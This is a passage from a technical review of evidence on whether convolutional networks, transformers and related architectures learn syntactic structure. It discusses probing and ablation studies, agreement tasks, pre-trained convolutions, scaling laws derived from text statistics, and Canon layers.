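Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, studied a neural cellular automaton, a relative of the convolutional network that applies one small set of filters over and over. It works on a square grid with a cell for every pair of tokens. At each step, every cell updates its two numbers from its neighbourhood and the tokens of its row and column. The network has 18,658 parameters. Its task is to decide whether a string is a valid arithmetic expression under the grammar

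$$E \to E + T \mid T, \qquad T \to T \times F \mid F, \qquad F \to (E) \mid \text{id}.$$

The only training signal is whether the corner cell, which stands for the whole string, gives the right verdict.

After training on strings of up to 12 tokens, the automaton was right on every test string of up to 1,000 tokens. However, the valid strings in this test had no nested brackets, and a two-state machine can recognise expressions such as id + id × id. On purely nested expressions, the automaton failed at depths of two or more. When Wei made about 30 per cent of the training strings deeply nested (depth two to four), it handled nesting up to depth ten but did worse on long strings than before.

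The grid started blank and settled into a pattern that resembled a parsing chart. One of the two numbers in each cell correlated with the chart entries for $E$ at 0.71 across 200 expressions, and the correlation averaged 0.60 over ten training runs. On three other context-free languages, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.25. On two regular languages, the grid stayed almost uniform.

Shuffling the cells at every step reduced accuracy to 54 per cent, so the network depends on their arrangement. But when Wei froze the half of the grid that corresponds to the chart, accuracy was still 85 per cent. Apparently, most test strings can be classified without a chart.

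A transformer with about nine times as many parameters also classified the unnested strings perfectly up to 1,000 tokens and failed at nesting depths of two or more. Its attention concentrated on a few tokens near the start of the string and showed nothing resembling a chart. Networks with the same successes and failures can therefore have very different internal patterns.

### Removing what a probe finds

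A direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove or alter that information and see how the output changes. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) used syntactic probes to alter language models' internal vectors in this way. Two studies from 2026 ran this kind of test on brackets, where the correct computation is known, and their findings seem to conflict.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on well-nested strings with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. Probes could decode the nesting depth at each position, but removing the directions that encoded it had almost no effect on the predictions. On the harder versions of the task, blocking attention from a closing position to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points for brackets at least ten positions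 apart, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about one point.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found that depth was essential for predicting strings that mix several kinds of bracket, where each kind must balance but different kinds may cross, as in $([)]$. Removing a single direction tied to the depth of one kind from the transformer's internal representations reduced the share of strings predicted without any error to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

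Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. With crossing brackets, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth of its kind is above zero, so depth nearly determines the answer. Singh also removed the direction just before the output layer, where the answer has to be present in some form. With nested brackets, the network has to know which kind was opened last, which can't be determined from depth. Even so, further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the depth and distance directions help the attention layer find the matching bracket.

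A successful probe therefore can't establish that a network uses hidden symbols to make its predictions. Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Zhao and colleagues removed the symbols that their probes found, so their experiments leave this question open. A much stronger test of the claim that transformers parse would be to remove the symbols from a middle layer and check whether the predictions change as they would for a parser that had lost those symbols.

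### How a convolutional network could track adjacent spans

Even less is known about ordinary convolutional networks on trees of varying shape. These networks have to join symbols only when their spans are adjacent. In $abcde$, for example, they have to join $P$ with $Q$ but not with $U$. The transformers of Allen-Zhu and Li can store a symbol at the last token of its span because they keep one vector for each token. The cellular automaton has a cell for every pair of tokens, and the Inside Neural Network has a slot for every span. The convolutional network in the symbol- and rule-replacement tests had windows that each matched one unit of the tree, so neighbouring vectors always belonged to adjacent spans.

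The convolutional network that Parley and colleagues trained on varying trees has none of these aids. With a stride of 2, neighbouring vectors in layer $\ell$ are $2^\ell$ tokens apart, while a span can start at any token. The network could still use its channels to record each span's exact position and length. Two levels above the tokens, a span has one of four starting points relative to the nearest vector and one of six lengths (4 to 9 tokens). With 16 symbols, that makes 384 combinations, which fit into 1,024 channels. Three levels up, there are 2,560 combinations, so they would have to share channels.

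The network may also work without this record if, as Parley and colleagues suggest, non-adjacent candidates correlate too weakly with the label to matter. If the network tracks adjacency, its response to $P$ followed by $Q$ should disappear when an extra token separates them. Otherwise, much of the response should remain. Nobody seems to have run this test.

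## Evidence from natural language and from networks that mix convolution with attention

With an artificial grammar, an experimenter can check a network against the true tree and choose filter sizes that match the grammar's phrase lengths. Neither is possible with ordinary text. Phrases vary in length, word meanings often reveal the same information as the syntax, and a few constructions, such as the crossed dependencies between verbs and objects in Swiss German, fit no context-free grammar. Results on ordinary text are therefore harder to interpret, and many of them measure something other than parsing.

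### Agreement and logical inference

The usual test of syntax on real sentences is whether a model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject when another noun is nearer to the verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, found that an LSTM chose the wrong verb form 17 per cent of the time when four nouns of the opposite grammatical number stood between the subject and the verb.

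Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, compared LSTMs with transformers of two to four layers on the same sentences. They left out convolutional networks because attention has direct access to every earlier word. The LSTM did slightly but consistently better, both as a language model and when trained only to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. Its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns.

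Part of the LSTM's lead may come from being the better language model rather than from learning more about tree structure. Its perplexity was 67.06, against 69.14 for the transformer, and Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) found in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* that perplexity predicts how well recurrent networks handle long-distance agreement. That can't explain the LSTM's lead when both networks were trained on verb number alone. Still, longer training and a different objective later reversed the transformers' answers on English questions, so I would not draw a general conclusion about attention from a 2018 result on small networks.

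Tran and colleagues' other task used an artificial language with six words and the operators "and", "or" and "not". The network had to classify the logical relation, such as entailment or contradiction, between two bracketed formulas. LSTMs and transformers did about equally well after training on formulas with up to 12 operators. When the training formulas had at most six operators, the LSTM did better both on formulas of the lengths seen in training and on longer ones.

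In their control experiment, a model that ignored word order scored below 59 per cent on the artificial formulas but 77 per cent on a standard set of English sentence pairs. A network can therefore do well on this kind of real-text benchmark without using much syntax.

### Robot commands

Convolutional networks have produced parse trees for real sentences, though in a narrow domain. In *An Analysis of Subtask-Dependency in Robot Command Interpretation with Dilated CNNs*, Eppe, Alpay and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on 2,500 commands such as "place the green pyramid on top of red brick" and tested it on 909 more. The network wrote each tree as a bracketed string, which counted as correct only if the whole tree was right.

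The researchers ran 72 experiments, varying the dilation (the gaps in the filters) and how much of the work they did for the network. The gaps stayed at one, grew steadily or doubled from layer to layer. The help included splitting the text into words and rebuilding the tree from a list of its leaves. With the most help, the network got 71.8 per cent of the trees right. With dilation, it got 71.1 per cent right when it read single characters and wrote the whole tree itself. Dilation helped most in experiments like these, where the strings are longest.

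Much of the benefit of dilation probably comes from its longer reach. The part of the network that produces the output has eight blocks of four layers, with filters of width 2. Without dilation, it can use about 33 symbols of its own output. If the gaps between filter inputs double with each layer and reset at the start of each block, it can use 121. The tree for the pyramid command is about 220 characters long. These gaps follow a fixed schedule, whereas those in the Inside Neural Network follow the possible splits of a span. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether dilation helps by matching the tree.

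The benchmark is also easy to parse, because its trees are so regular that the order of the leaves determines their shape. In the word-level experiments, the network mostly got the shape right but confused colours and objects. A system that combined a hand-written grammar with learning scored 90.5 per cent on the benchmark.

### Convolution after pre-training

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* They replaced self-attention with convolution in a transformer with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, which gave models of about 230 million parameters. They trained both the transformer and the convolutional models for 524,000 steps to fill in missing stretches of web text, then trained them further on each task. The convolutional models kept the attention that connects the decoder to the encoder.

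The table gives percentages after pre-training. For the four classification tasks, the last column shows the best of three convolutional designs.

| Task | Transformer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| News topic (AGNews) | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Meaning of new phrase combinations (COGS) | 77.5 | 76.9 |
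| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | about 84 | about 75 |
| Answers from a passage (SQuAD, F1) | about 90 | about 70 |

The convolutional networks won by small margins, and they had more chances to win because three designs were compared with one transformer. On TREC, the lead was three of the 500 test questions. A reader can often recognize a toxic comment or a sports report by its vocabulary, so these tasks provide little evidence about whether the networks learn tree structure.

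COGS comes closest of the seven to testing structure. The model has to translate a sentence into a logical formula, and the harder test set combines words and phrases in ways that did not appear in training. The two kinds of network scored nearly the same on that set, and both scored 95 per cent on familiar combinations.

The convolutional models fell far behind on tasks that required relating two texts. Tay and colleagues attribute this to the lack of attention between the texts, and adding a single layer of it to the encoder raised the MultiNLI score to about 83. However, the two sentences in many MultiNLI pairs could already interact, because twelve layers with windows of seven tokens reach 36 tokens in either direction. Their claim that the sentences had no way to interact is therefore too strong. A better explanation is that convolution combines tokens by their distance, whereas attention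 can select a token by its content, regardless of its position.

### Correlations in real text

The theory of learning from correlations makes predictions about real text without requiring its parse trees. Cagnetta and Wyart's 2024 evidence for the theory was limited to character-level text and very short contexts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tested it on ordinary tokens with GPT-2- and LLaMA-style transformers in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

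They start from two measurements on a corpus. One is the strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart, which falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The other is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous $n$, which approaches its floor roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, sampling noise is of order $P^{-1/2}$, so a learner can detect correlations only up to a distance

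$$n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss is the uncertainty left by a context of $n^*$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}_\infty \sim (n^*)^{-\gamma} \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The same formula holds for the artificial grammars. In an RHM with two children per symbol, doubling the distance between two tokens adds one rule on each side of the path that connects them, which divides their correlation by $m$. The excess uncertainty falls to a fraction $f$ of its previous value. With $m=4$ and $f=1/4$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 2 and the exponent is 1/2, the same as the transformer's exponent in last-token prediction.

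For real text, the exponents are much smaller. The last two columns follow from them.

| Corpus | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Predicted exponent | Data to double the usable context | Data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.4 times | about 40 times |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.7 times | about 140 times |

TinyStories consists of short stories written by language models, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. On both datasets, the loss fell at about the predicted rate. The loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto one another after rescaling by powers of $n$ taken from the two measurements.

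The prediction is not fully independent of the networks. Counting cannot give the uncertainty for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of their largest training runs. Several other kinds of model, including one without attention, gave similar values, so $\gamma$ is plausibly a property of the text. The range is also limited, since the usable context was a few tens of tokens at the largest training sizes, and in WikiText the correlations follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens.

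I think this is good evidence for the account of how data extend a model's context, but weaker evidence for tree structure. A hierarchy produces correlations that fall as a power of distance, whereas correlations in a simple finite-state process fall exponentially. But the derivation doesn't involve a grammar, and any text with the same two exponents would lead to the same prediction.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) makes a different prediction, about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A theory based on probabilistic context-free grammars implies that this process goes through an abrupt transition, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. These results are evidence of a layered structure in the data, but the experiments don't compare architectures.

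It is still unknown whether convolutional networks would improve faster than transformers on real text. Cagnetta and colleagues did not train any convolutional networks, but they think a broad class of deep networks, perhaps including convolutional ones, may share the same exponent. They doubt that the advantage from weight sharing on fixed trees carries over to next-token prediction in natural language.

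### Short convolutions inside a transformer

Designers need not choose between the two operations. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, added very small convolutions, called Canon layers, to transformers and other language models. At position $t$, a Canon layer adds to the vector $h_t$ a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

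The symbol $\odot$ means that every coordinate has its own weight. The full version has four such layers in each transformer block: one before and one inside the attention part, and one before and one inside the feed-forward part. Together they increase a small model's parameter count by less than 0.5%.

The motivation for Canon layers is that attention is a roundabout way to reach the previous token. Suppose a string contains $A\,B$ and later another $A$, and the model should answer $B$. Because the first $A$ can't hold information about the $B$ after it, one attention layer has to copy $A$ into the position of $B$ so that a second layer can find it there. A Canon layer does this copying directly. In a test that required copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, but 16 were enough with Canon layers.

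The grammar task builds on one of the grammars from Allen-Zhu and Li's probing study. A new version has one more level and sentences of up to about 1,000 tokens. The model writes a whole sentence from scratch, and a parser accepts or rejects it. The main findings were:

- Canon layers improved a transformer with rotary embeddings, a form of relative position encoding, on the deeper grammar, but it still struggled.
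- Without any position encoding, the transformer failed almost completely. Canon layers made it competitive, though it remained weaker on the grammar than a transformer with rotary embeddings.
- Three models that replace attention with a fixed-size running memory did about equally well once all had Canon layers, and worse than the transformer.
- One of those models, Gated DeltaNet, comes with a short convolution built in. Removing it ruined performance on the grammar.

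Allen-Zhu estimates that Canon layers let a transformer handle structure about twice as hard, assuming that difficulty grows with the cube of sentence length, as a chart parser's running time does. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for a trained transformer.

The results suggest that Canon layers and attention handle different levels of the grammar. A Canon layer's window of four tokens covers any pair or triple at the bottom of the grammar, so the layer can combine the whole unit in one vector. Higher up, the ends of neighbouring spans are usually more than three tokens apart, so something else, presumably attention, has to join them. This is my inference, and although it would fit the position results, no probe has tested it.

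The convolution's weights matter surprisingly little. Canon layers with fixed random weights already gave large gains, so the benefit can't come mainly from filters that learn to recognise phrases, as they do in a convolutional network. On a task that requires following a chain of links, Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain, so combining neighbouring tokens at the start doesn't fully explain the benefit either. Allen-Zhu hypothesises that the local connections speed up the learning of deeper steps by letting training signals reach earlier tokens more directly.

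### From small grammars to large language models

The benefit at first seemed to disappear on real text. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures were smaller than those between random starts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text. Each table cell gives the score without Canon layers, then with them. MMLU, one of the 13 benchmarks in the average, tests knowledge and problem solving.

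| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |

All these models trained on a trillion tokens. At every size, even the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average than the best run without them. The largest model with Canon layers needed about 28 per cent fewer tokens to reach the final MMLU score of the largest model without them. However, the Canon models also apply rotary embeddings to only a quarter of each attention head, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Canon layers.

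Such pairing is necessary because the effect of architecture is small. On a ten-task average, Canon layers raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 62.6 to 63.6. A similar transformer that Nvidia had trained on the same text, with the same budget, scored 60.1, so differences in training can matter more than the change of architecture. Nvidia's scores with two other collections of web text were 57.0 and 53.2. A one-point difference between models from two laboratories is therefore not evidence about the effect of convolution or attention.

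The experiments are also consistent with Tay and colleagues' account of what attention contributes. Allen-Zhu gave the models a few birth years, mixed in 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of the years. Both 8-billion-parameter transformers answered correctly more than 97 per cent of the time. The models of that size with a running memory, all of which had short convolutions, were correct at most 68.2 per cent of the time, although they matched or beat the transformers on most standard benchmarks.

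Combining two facts was much harder. The models read three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had to give Bob's year without writing out any steps. The largest transformers got about half right, compared with a third for guessing, and all the others scored close to a third. Exploratory hybrids of attention and running memory were not reliable either. These models are small by current standards and had not been trained in step-by-step reasoning, so the result applies to what they can do in a single pass after learning from a trillion tokens of web text.

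None of these benchmarks isolates syntax. Canon layers helped on both the deep grammar and real text, but the first gain may come from better handling of nested phrases and the second from faster learning of facts. The 16 transformers from the large study are public, in pairs that differ only in the Canon recipe. Testing those pairs on agreement across many intervening nouns would show whether the gain on the grammar extends to English syntax.
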